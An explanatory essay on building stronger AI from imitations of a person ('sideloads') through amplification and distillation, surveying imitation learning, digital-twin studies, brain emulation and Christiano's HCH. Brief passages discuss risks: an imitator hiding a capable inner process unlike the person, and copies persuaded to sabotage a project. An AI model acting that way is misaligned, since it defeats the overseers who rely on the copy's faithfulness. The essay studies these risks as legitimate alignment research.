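# Amplifying and distilling imitated humans: can sideloads bootstrap stronger AI?

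## What are a sideload, amplification and distillation?

A sideload is a working imitation of a particular person that a computer learns from the person's behavior, and sometimes from recordings of the person's brain, without a full brain scan. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, propose building stronger systems from such imitations by alternating two steps. Amplification gets better answers from an imitation by giving it more time, copies of itself, tools or assistants, without further training. Distillation trains a faster or less compute-intensive system to reproduce those better answers. The researchers hope that a system developed from a trusted person this way would become more capable than that person while keeping the same aims.

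Suppose that Hana, a mathematician, has spent a year on a conjecture about why neural networks cope with data they have never seen. She lets a laboratory record her drafts, referee reports, messages to co-authors, and hours of thinking aloud at a whiteboard. Engineers train a model on the recordings until, given a half-finished argument, it writes the next line roughly as she would. This model is her sideload, and the engineers set it to work on the conjecture. At first it does no better than Hana, and probably somewhat worse. They then give it a proof checker and let it hand out lemmas to twenty copies of itself. This amplified team gets further than Hana did alone, but each answer now takes about twenty-one times as much computation. To reduce this, the engineers collect the team's questions and final answers and train a single new model to answer such questions directly. This distilled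 student can serve as the assistant in the next, larger effort.

More simply, they could have run the first sideload faster and changed nothing else. At a hundred times human speed, a year of Hana's thinking takes less than four days. This is called speedup, and it is the baseline for judging the more elaborate procedure.

The recording half of the story is close to a real proposal. Manifund's *Sideloading creating human mind model to automatically evaluate AI decisions*, an appeal on a site where donors fund research projects, describes a sideload of a consenting AI safety researcher, built from papers, reviews, correspondence and structured interviews. Colleagues would read answers to new technical questions and judge whether the researcher or the copy had written them. The copy would then review research and look for flaws in proposals, tasks that require scarce senior judgement. The blind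 test measures fidelity, so a copy that passed it perfectly would be as good as the researcher but no better.

### Uploads, sideloads and prompted characters

An upload, or whole brain emulation, copies the brain's mechanism. Someone would have to map Hana's brain in enough detail to simulate it, and the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* puts the number of neurons in the tens of billions and the points of connection at more than 100 trillion. A sideload copies her behaviour, using whatever mechanism the training process finds. Hana's upload would meet an unfamiliar problem with the same (simulated) brain she would use, so it should react as she would. Her sideload is based only on the recorded cases, and two models that match her equally well on those cases can behave differently on new ones.

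Uploads still matter to the argument because they suggest that the goal is reachable. If someone scanned Hana and ran a copy that thought faster than she does, the copy would be more capable than Hana and would very likely still care about her and about much of what she cares about. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes this as an existence proof that a stronger agent can share a weaker one's aims, in some cases near-perfectly, though it grants that this will not hold for every human. For a world without the scanner, it proposes a program that learns about the person from her behaviour, from psychology and from the physics and chemistry of the brain, and approximates the upload more closely over time.

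Prompting a language model to play a person is different again, because it involves no training. The user describes the person in the prompt and the model generates the rest. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) gives the example of a one-line prompt telling the model that it is Lenin, resurrected in 2030. The result can hold a conversation, but it is limited to the information about Lenin already in the model, reasons only as well as the model does, and lacks the fine detail of his style. Turchin and Sitelew's own method replaces the one line with a book-length prompt that the living subject keeps correcting, and they call the result a sideload too.

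They also separate the "sideload", meaning the personality, from the "sideload's AI", the process that computes it and that may know far more than the person. This is awkward for bootstrapping. If a model prompted to imitate Hana solves a problem that Hana could not, the ability may come from the model's vast training text rather than from any amplification of Hana. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* keeps the two apart for safety reasons. It recommends building the imitation from scratch rather than from a huge pretrained model, so that the agent will probably not begin much smarter than the human even if the other precautions fall short.

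Using brain data to train a network does not by itself make it a sideload either. *WBE and DRL* describes a middle way in which recordings from people guide ordinary training. For example, a network trained to match where human drivers look does not have to discover for itself which parts of the road matter. It learns an average brain's sense of what is important and is not meant to resemble any particular person.

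### Egan's novel and the later senses of the word

The word "sideload" comes from *Zendegi*, a 2010 novel by the science fiction writer Greg Egan. Nasim, a computer scientist in a near-future Tehran, runs a virtual-reality gaming company and wants characters that can respond when players do something unexpected. She starts with a brain map that other scientists made from thousands of dead donors, then adds scans of living people to give it individual traits. Her first success is a virtual double of the national football team's captain, whom she scans while he replays matches in his head. The double plays well enough for fans to join it in virtual matches. People who build sideloads today work in a similar order when they take a model trained on many people's text and fit it to one person.

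Greg Egan's novel calls the technique "side-loading", according to Logos con carne's blog review, *Egan* (2022). Nasim side-loads sets of skills because this takes less computing than uploading them, according to the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand's review. The novel also features a rich man who wants to become the first full-personality upload (Letson, 2010, *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*).

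In the main plot, Martin, a widowed journalist with cancer, asks Nasim for something harder, a virtual father who can go on guiding his young son. He tests the proxy by entering the game disguised as the boy and misbehaving, and is appalled by how badly it overreacts. The book's last line, as quoted by Logos con carne, is "If you want to make it human, make it whole." Turchin and Sitelew credit Egan with the idea but summarize the ending differently, saying that small adjustments go on until the copy is indistinguishable from the original. The reviewer's account, in which the attempt fails, is more detailed and fits the last line. So in the book that named the method, a partial copy is good enough for football but not for a father's judgement. An alignment researcher who wants to hand decisions to a sideload is asking for something much closer to the father's judgement.

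Later users have given the word different meanings. *OpenSideloading*, Turchin's project page, last updated in November 2025, uses it only for a mind model of a living person, made with that person's help, and ties the method to language models with very long prompts. A commenter under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, who works on such models, glosses it as "approximate uploading". This broad sense covers any approximate copy of one individual, including Hana's case, whatever recordings and learning method are used.

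Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, uses the related term "superimitation", and *Shouldn't we just superimitate low-res uploads?* quotes her definition. A superimitator receives another agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and then pursues the same goals "but significantly better". It would work out what Hana was trying to do and avoid her mistakes, which a good sideload would reproduce.

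### Imitation learning

Engineers usually make a sideload by imitation learning. They train a system to predict what a demonstrator does in each situation, then let it act on its predictions. Egan described the principle twenty years before *Zendegi*, in a 1990 short story about a device in the skull that receives everything the brain receives and learns to produce the same output.

Each training example pairs a situation *x* (the page in front of Hana, the last thing her co-author wrote) with the action *a* that she took. The model assigns a probability to every possible action in the situation, and training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the action she took. The usual penalty for each recorded choice is −ln *p*(*a*|*x*), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her action, which is small when that probability is high.

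Suppose that at a certain kind of dead end, Hana looks for a counterexample 70 times in 100 and tries a stronger lemma the other 30. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the counterexample a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, and no other split has a lower loss than 70/30. This is true even if the counterexample is always the right move, because the model is trained to match what Hana does, including how often she makes mistakes.

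To use the finished model, we draw an action at random according to its predicted probabilities, add that action to the situation, and run the model again to predict the next one. Repeating this line by line produces pages of work that should read like hers.

Scoring by probability gives the learner a harder task than Hana's, because it must estimate how likely she was to take each possible action, while she only has to take one. A program that simulated her could produce one choice per run, but it would need a great many runs to estimate the odds. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared such a predictor to an alien actress, who must be smarter than the person she plays. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts the argument. Training for prediction could then produce, inside the imitator, a capable process that is nothing like the person and couldn't be relied on to behave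 like her on new problems.

The essay proposes using brain recordings to make the prediction easier. Predicting an agent who always does the same thing in the same state is no harder than simulating her, so the more the learner can see of Hana's state, the less it needs an actress. If the recordings are too fresh, the learner can read off a decision she has already made, so the essay proposes using older and older recordings as training goes on. The learner must also see everything in Hana's surroundings that affects her. If an email arrives in the middle of a proof and the recording leaves it out, the model has to guess what the email says as well as how she responds. The essay calls this the biggest obstacle to getting the proposal right, and its author does not know how hard it would be to remove in practice.

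### The loop

No part of the imitation objective rewards being better than Hana. The gain has to come from amplification, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a scheme of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a way to bank each gain and build on it. Write H for the person and Aₙ for the assistant after n rounds:

- A₀ imitates H.
- Bₙ is H assisted by copies of Aₙ.
- Engineers train Aₙ₊₁ to match Bₙ.

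In the first round, Hana works with copies of her own sideload. She splits a problem into pieces, hands them out to the copies and combines their answers. A₁ learns to produce the combined answer directly. In the second round, she works with copies of A₁, and A₂ learns from that team's answers. If the training went well, each copy of A₁ is about as good as the whole first-round team. Hana doesn't have to take part in every session. Her sideload can replace her, but it adds its own errors to each round.

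Amplification supplies all the new capability here, but it also multiplies the compute needed. If every member of a team of twenty were itself a team of twenty, and so on, four rounds would put 160,000 imitations on the bottom level. (The idealised tree in which people consult copies of themselves without limit is called HCH.) Distillation reduces the tree to one model after each round, so the fourth round takes about as much compute to run as the first, as long as the student isn't much larger than its predecessor.

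Distillation saves compute but may reduce quality. Suppose ability is a single number X, and each round of amplification adds *a* and each round of distillation subtracts *d*. After n identical rounds, ability is X + n(*a* − *d*), so it rises only if *a* is larger than *d*. Real ability is not a single number, and *a* and *d* need not stay fixed. If the team's answers become harder to compress as they improve, *d* grows, and progress can stall even though every amplification still helps.

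In Christiano's own version, the rounds are less clearly separated than in the symbols, because amplification runs alongside the training. He also prefers to distill by training the student to take actions the team would approve of, rather than to copy the team's answers. The team has to judge the actions because, once the student is good enough, an unaided human could no longer follow what it is doing.

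Whether such a loop can carry a system past the person it started from depends on *a*. Copies of Hana working together have to solve problems that Hana can't solve alone. Distillation has a separate limit. Some of the team's answers may take so much computation that no single fast model can reproduce them, so distillation would save nothing where the team is most useful. Even a loop that overcomes both problems has to do better than speedup, which needs no second model and adds no further copying errors. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* puts speed first, suggesting that people who could run their own emulations might do alignment research a hundred times faster, and only afterwards take on the harder problem of making the emulation a better reasoner. If imitations level off near the ability of the people they copy, a possibility called the imitation plateau, extra computing power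 may provide only more speed and more copies.

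## How closely can a person be imitated today?

Every later round of the loop builds on A₀, the first imitation, so a poor A₀ is a serious handicap. To help build it, Hana could give the engineers anything from a file of notes about herself to a scan of her whole brain. The less invasive methods already work to some extent, and researchers have measured how well some of them do. The more invasive ones should capture more of how she thinks, but for humans they are still only proposals.

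### A long prompt

Turchin's book-length prompt needs only a language model that can read that much text at once. The main task is choosing what to include. Turchin and Sitelew rank facts by how well they predict the person's behaviour. Age, birthplace and mother tongue predict a lot. A schoolteacher's name predicts very little, and a forgotten phone number predicts nothing. The 100 to 500 most predictive facts go into the prompt, so the model takes all of them into account in every answer. Less predictive memories go into a separate file, which the model searches when they are relevant to a question. Chat logs supply the style, and "automatic writing", in which the subject writes down thoughts without editing them, supplies some of the inner monologue.

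After about a month of work, Turchin estimated that his own sideload got 70% of the facts about him right and 20% of his "vibe", meaning his style and personality. He scored it near zero on "brilliant insights", meaning new and valuable ideas that still sound like him. He also guessed that the files covered about a tenth of what he could in principle write down from memory. He was rating a copy of himself that ran on 2024 models, so the exact numbers mean little, but the order of the three scores is believable. Hana can list facts about her life much more easily than she can explain why one lemma looks promising to her and another doesn't, and what she can't put into words never reaches the prompt. A stronger model given the same prompt would have better ideas, but they might not be ideas she would have had.

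### Interviews and surveys

Social scientists have measured imitation more carefully. They ask the copy, which they often call a digital twin, questions whose answers it has not seen, then compare its answers with the living person's.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers simulated each participant by putting the interview transcript in a language model's prompt and telling the model to answer as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) quotes the best-known result from the 2024 version of the paper, that the simulations matched participants'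 answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, they report these rates of agreement with the participants' first answers:

| Basis for the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
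| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is the practical ceiling, because people change about a fifth of their answers in two weeks. The richest simulation scores 92% of that ceiling, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% with no knowledge of the individual. It is fairer to measure from the common-answer score, and the simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that score and the ceiling.

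The interviews did not help predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the richest simulation missed those choices by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than a simulation based on demographics (0.27) or simply predicting the average choice (0.28). The participants' two sets of choices differed from each other by 0.21. The simulated players stayed closer to the choices that earn the most money than real people did. A two-hour interview about someone's life apparently contains little information about how they will act with money at stake.

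Toubia and colleagues used surveys and made their data public. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and common biases. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering, over four sessions. The last session repeated some of the earlier experiments, and people's answers agreed with their first ones at a rate of 81.7%. Digital twins built from the data reached 72% accuracy on questions held back from them.

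Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The 164 outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and whether someone would share a news article. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.833. Twins given all the personal data averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographics averaged 0.746, which was not significantly different, and a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

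The personal data did help to rank people, for example by who was more likely to share the article. The correlation between twins and humans rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197 with all the personal data, which is still weak. The twins also varied less than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other base models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data, but the highest correlation from any variant was 0.232.

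Park and colleagues found copies that resemble their originals, while Peng and colleagues found slightly adjusted versions of a generic model, partly because the two groups used different models and scores. The distance between the personal data and the test questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. The engineers want Hana's sideload for problems that her records do not cover, such as an unsolved conjecture, so their case is much more like Peng and colleagues' test.

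### Fine-tuning on writing and on choices

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, so that the imitation is stored in the model's weights instead of its prompt. For Hana's sideload, the data would be her drafts, letters and referee reports. Fine-tuning needs far more text than a list of facts, but the model can pick up habits she has never noticed. It still misses whatever she doesn't write down, such as the ideas she rejected in her head and why.

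*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the limits of imitation with a model trained on a diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. The diarist would remember the event or say that they didn't. A diary contains too little information to determine its writer's brain, because many different minds could have written the same pages.

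Survey scores are a poor measure of how well a copy imitates someone's writing style. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the participants' own wording, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, which reached 75.2%, but they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions, not on one person's prose.

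Centaur, the best-known model fine-tuned on human behaviour, likewise imitates people in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The average loss per choice, using the −ln *p* penalty from imitation learning, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models for each task. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment and also did well on some tasks not in its training data.

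These scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices, whereas a sideload has to continue from its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two can differ, using a game with two slot machines. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns they swap. People rarely switch machines from one turn to the next, so a rule that just repeats the person's last choice predicts most turns correctly. But when the same rule plays by itself, it stays on the losing machine after the swap.

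Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When the researchers let it play alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. They also gave it the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. Centaur had not trained on this test, and it kept using old rules, or dropped correct ones, much more often than people do. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, on a different slot-machine game, and found that it scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues tested the same kind of game and found that Centaur's choices did not improve over the turns as people's do. The final score alone is weak evidence of a good imitation, because two players can play quite differently and still finish with similar totals.

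Other critics doubt that Centaur responds to the task at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order always to answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have obeyed and stopped predicting people well. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, presumably by picking up patterns in the sequence of answers. It did worse than with the real instructions, so it was not ignoring them completely. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Centaur can repeat lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and it either remembers a whole list or loses all of it, according to lecture slides from the University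 of Edinburgh.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and so can't lead to a theory of cognition. But a sideload doesn't have to be a theory, and Binz and colleagues found that training on behaviour made Centaur's internal states better at predicting people's brain activity.

### Why survey answers say little about research

Even if a twin of Hana matched her survey answers as consistently as she repeats them herself, the engineers wouldn't know whether it could do her job. A survey question has a handful of possible answers, and much of the score comes from knowing what most people would say, but an open conjecture has no usual answer. The engineers want Hana for the judgement that other mathematicians lack, but the twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were weakest at capturing what distinguishes a person from others like them.

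Most builders of digital twins aren't trying to reproduce a person exactly. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation" and sets the standard as behaviour that a similar person could have shown. That is a sensible target for market research, but not for a laboratory that wants to imitate Hana in particular, because a similar person would be a different mathematician.

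Research also takes many steps, and each depends on earlier ones. If, on one step in a hundred, a copy makes a serious mistake that Hana would have avoided, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without such a mistake. This need not ruin the project, because Hana makes mistakes too, and recovers by noticing that an approach has stopped working and trying something else. The card-sorting test measures a simple version of that skill, and Centaur did badly on it. A better base model might well do better, but a high score for predicting single answers would not show whether it had the skill.

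A copy can also be inaccurate because it performs better than the person. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins in Peng and colleagues' studies tended to show perfect knowledge where their human counterparts made mistakes. Hana's sideload may also prove things that she couldn't, using knowledge from its base model. To test whether it shares her judgement, the engineers need problems that Hana and the base model would approach differently. Manifund's blind test comes closer to testing this than any survey does, although the colleagues in it judge separate answers rather than a year's work.

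### Recordings of the brain and body

All the methods so far record what Hana does, and the learner has to infer what was happening in her head. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth proposes giving the learner some of this information through brain recordings and other measurements from her body, to make prediction easy enough that the learner can succeed by simulating her.

Write *a*(*t*) for what Hana does at time *t*, *x*(*t*) for what she has seen and heard up to then, and *n*(*t* − Δ) for brain recordings that stop some time Δ earlier. Training then lowers the loss

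−ln *p*( *a*(*t*) | *x*(*t*), *n*(*t* − Δ) ).

If Δ is close to zero, the learner can read off a decision Hana has already made, which Wyeth describes as a form of overfitting. A model that relied on this shortcut would be useless without a live Hana connected to it.

Wyeth would therefore increase Δ as training goes on, but does not give a schedule. With a gap of, say, a second, the learner must fill in the end of a thought, while with a gap of, say, several minutes, it must carry a whole line of reasoning forward from an old brain state. Simulating Hana's thinking then becomes a good way to do so. If this works, the finished imitation should need brain data only as a starting point, if at all.

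But a longer gap also gives the outside world more time to affect Hana, and Wyeth's main worry is that the learner will have to predict that world as well. To avoid this, the inputs must entirely "screen off" the world beyond Hana, so that knowing more about it would not help the learner predict her. If they don't, training rewards the learner for modelling her colleagues and whatever else affects her, and it may become a powerful predictor of the world instead of a faithful copy of one person.

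Wyeth therefore expects the training to need a very carefully constructed environment, perhaps a room that logs everything Hana sees and hears. Such a room would provide cleaner data, but from a narrower range of situations, so the copy's behaviour on new problems would matter even more. A commenter under the essay doubted that the copy would handle new problems well, because neural networks have a long record of failing on data unlike their training data. Wyeth answered that networks are rapidly getting better at handling such data in practice and that theorists are starting to understand why. He offers no experiment on brain recordings, so the idea has not yet been shown to work even for simple actions.

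Current instruments would also limit the input. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scanners and scalp electrodes can follow the whole brain from outside the skull, but they can't pick out single neurons. Implanted probes can, and the best record several thousand at once. Hana has about 86 billion neurons, so the probes would record far fewer than one in a million of them. The learner would have to infer the rest from her behaviour, as it does on the less invasive routes.

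### A full brain scan

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation needs a map of the connections between neurons, recordings of how the neurons behave, and a computer model that fits the two together. The map comes from a dead brain, which technicians preserve, cut into slices tens of nanometres thick and image with electron microscopes. The recordings have to come from the same brain while it is alive, so Hana's emulation could be completed only after her death.

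Researchers have finished this kind of map for several adult fruit flies. They have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and are still correcting the tracing. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish. At that price, mapping Hana's brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Even a perfect map would leave a great deal out, because electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Nobody can yet reliably work out how a brain behaves from its wiring alone. No recording method has captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

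Computing power is less of an obstacle to emulating a brain than knowing what to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. Scientists still disagree about whether a faithful emulation must include hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or individual proteins, and they have no standard test of faithfulness.

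Without such a test, recent claims are hard to judge. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems has connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Hana has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly model, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes modelling a whole human brain as still "out of reach". For now, A₀ would therefore have to be a copy learned mainly from what Hana says, writes and does.

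## How could amplification exceed the imitated person?

A perfect copy of Hana, given the same time on a problem, should do exactly as well as she would. To get better results without further training, the engineers can let it think for longer, run it many times and keep the best result, have copies vote, divide the problem among copies, or give it tools. How much these methods help depends largely on whether someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

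### Five sources of gain

The copy can think for longer without an outside check, as long as it notices its own dead ends. Yudkowsky describes the limit of this approach in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique published with Christiano's replies on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He imagines a Go-playing network that finds slightly better moves each time it runs again on its own output. If the improvement stops after a hundred passes, another hundred add nothing, because the network gets no signal about which moves win games. Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than the person thinking for an unlimited time, but he expects people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

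Making many attempts helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct ones. Suppose a copy has a 2% chance of proving a certain lemma each time it tries. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 87% for a hundred attempts. But the engineers must then find a correct proof among nearly a hundred wrong ones. A program that checks formal proofs can do this. If they relied instead on a referee who accepted every correct proof and only 1% of the wrong ones, about a third of the accepted proofs would still be wrong. With no check, they can only pick an attempt at random, and the chance that it is correct is still 2%.

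Voting doesn't require a way to check answers, but the copies have to be right more often than wrong, and they can't all make the same mistakes. At the dead end, Hana looks for a counterexample 70% of the time and otherwise tries a stronger lemma. If the counterexample is the right move, a majority of five copies chooses it 84% of the time, so voting can reduce lapses that imitation training preserves. If the stronger lemma is the right move, voting lowers the chance of choosing it from 30% to 16%. Christiano makes a similar distinction about good behaviour in *Universality and security amplification*. A large group can outvote one copy that has a destructive urge on one day in a million, but if an argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, it will persuade ten copies too.

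Tools can supply the missing check, as the proof checker does, or add abilities that Hana never had. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than any human can. A team that used such a tool could easily outdo Hana, but some of the team's ability would come from the tool. The paper also suggests that automating human abilities and running them faster and at much larger scale could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve.

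Dividing a problem among copies is the most ambitious method, because it is meant for questions that no single copy could answer and no program could check. Most of the dispute about amplification concerns the limits of this method.

### HCH, one question at a time

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a person who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as the person would if the person had the machine too. (HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".) Write H(Q, M) for Hana's answer to question Q when she can consult machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

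M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

A commenter objected that many machines might satisfy this equation, including some weird ones. For example, suppose there were a message so persuasive that everyone who read it passed it on unchanged. A machine that gave this message in reply to every question could satisfy the equation without answering any of them.

Building the tree from the bottom avoids the circle. Let M₀ be Hana answering alone, M₁ be Hana consulting M₀, and so on. In practice it works like this:

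1. A copy of Hana receives a question and a time limit.
2. If she can answer it directly, she does.
3. Otherwise she writes simpler subquestions and sends each one to a fresh copy, who sees nothing else.
4. Those copies follow the same steps, until the bottom level, where they have to answer alone.
5. Each copy combines the answers she gets back and passes the result up.

A puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, shows the process. The task is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers, ignoring order. If we use 5 instead of 100, no part can be larger than 4, because the sum must have at least two parts. The copy at the top asks one copy to count the sums that contain a 4 and another to count the sums that don't. The second of these copies splits its case in the same way, by whether the sum contains a 3.

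| Question | Sums that use the largest part | Sums that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 5 from parts up to 4 | A 4 leaves 1 to make: 1 way | Parts up to 3: 5 ways | 6 |
| Make 5 from parts up to 3 | A 3 leaves 2 to make: 2 ways | Parts up to 2: 3 ways | 5 |
| Make 5 from parts up to 2 | A 2 leaves 3 to make: 2 ways | Parts of 1 only: 1 way | 3 |

The copy at the top only adds 1 and 5, and no copy lists all six sums. The same split works for 100, where the answer is 190,569,291, but the tree needs that many copies at the bottom if each one recognises a single sum. Most of this work is repetition, because fewer than 10,000 different questions of this kind can arise and the copies can't see each other's answers.

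A shared memory would fix this. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls the tree of isolated copies "weak HCH". In "strong HCH", the copies can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory. Copies organised this way could carry out any computer program by hand.

One copy had to think of the clever step, splitting the sums by their largest part, on its own, but the tree could then apply it millions of times. Hana's conjecture comes with no such trick, but Zhu suggests a general way to divide mathematical research. One copy lists possible approaches, and others try each approach and treat any new problem it raises in the same way. Copies can even divide the work of listing approaches by looking at separate features of the problem and asking whether anyone has solved something similar.

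The cost grows quickly. If every copy above the bottom asks ten subquestions and the tree has six levels below the top, the number of calls is

1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶ = 1,111,111.

At an hour per call, this tree takes about 127 years of nonstop thinking. With enough computers to run all the calls at each level in parallel, it takes seven hours. But if each subquestion depends on the answer to the one before, the copies must run one at a time, which takes the full 127 years. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach like his, so he could only treat a tree of this size as an ideal.

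Mistakes also multiply. Suppose each copy makes a mistake of her own on 1% of calls, and any mistake spoils every answer that depends on it. With one level of ten subquestions, the final answer is right 90% of the time. With two levels it is right 33% of the time, and with three levels almost never. If nine copies vote on each call and make their mistakes independently, the six-level tree gives the right answer about 99% of the time, using nine times as many calls. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that all nine share, and copies of one person are likely to share many.

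### How good must the first assistant be?

Christiano doesn't require the first assistant to be as capable as a human. He expects it to be better than people at some things and worse at others, like existing AI systems. The first round can even start with an assistant that does nothing, because the human can do all the work.

One sceptic found this hard to reconcile with a summary of IDA by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the summary, distillation produces a fast agent that "behaves as H would have behaved", where H is the human, without losing important aspects of what H values. The sceptic replied that such a training method could practically upload a person. After the first round, the developers would already have human-like workers running on computers, who could prevent dangerous AI and plan what to do next, so the later rounds would be unnecessary.

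Christiano called the wording sloppy. He treats the person as a rough upper limit on the distilled agent's intelligence, and doesn't expect the agent to share most of her values. It only has to try to help her get what she wants. He conceded that if only exact imitation could preserve the agent's aims, the scheme would never get started.

His answer works while the real Hana takes part, because a crude assistant can look things up and check routine steps while she decides how to divide the problem and which answers to believe. The sceptic's objection is much stronger if her sideload takes over that job, as it would in a pipeline that runs without her. The sideload would then have to choose subquestions well from the first round onward, and in the digital-twin studies, the copies were worst at capturing what sets one person apart from others.

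Extra copies may also never help if the first assistant's reasoning ability is below some minimum. According to Zhu, it must be a "universal reasoner", able to carry out any computation if it reflects for long enough. Christiano thinks that chimpanzees don't meet this threshold, but that most humans past some level of intelligence do. A faithful sideload of a mathematician should qualify, but one that repeats her phrases and can't check its own reasoning might not.

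### Can small steps add up to deep insight?

*Towards formalizing universality*, also by Christiano, states the underlying question: could large enough teams of humans carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or do some kinds of reasoning work even though humans fundamentally can't understand them? If such reasoning exists and matters, a system made only of steps that Hana understands will do worse than one without that restriction.

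Zhu defends the optimistic view by arguing that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. He asks whether someone with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could ever prove Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes the work take 100 times as long. Going from 180 to 120 takes three such drops, so the person would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

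The calculation depends on the factor of 100, for which Zhu offers no evidence. If the slower thinker can't grasp an idea at all, no amount of time will help. The calculation is also about one person who remembers two billion years of work. Doing the same amount of work with copies who each live for a day would take about 730 billion copies. Each would have to learn from notes what the others had done and still have time that day to add to it.

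The subquestions also have to be simpler than the question they came from. Christiano proposes a way to measure this in *Universality and security amplification*. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a person who makes up questions at random produces Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q),

so an unusual, very specific question counts as complex. Half the time, the person invents a bigger question and picks one of its N subquestions. A subquestion that belongs to many bigger questions will therefore come up often. "When did this happen?" helps to settle whether an event caused the Great Depression, and also whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If N is 16, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of all the ways to arrive at it. To achieve this, the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

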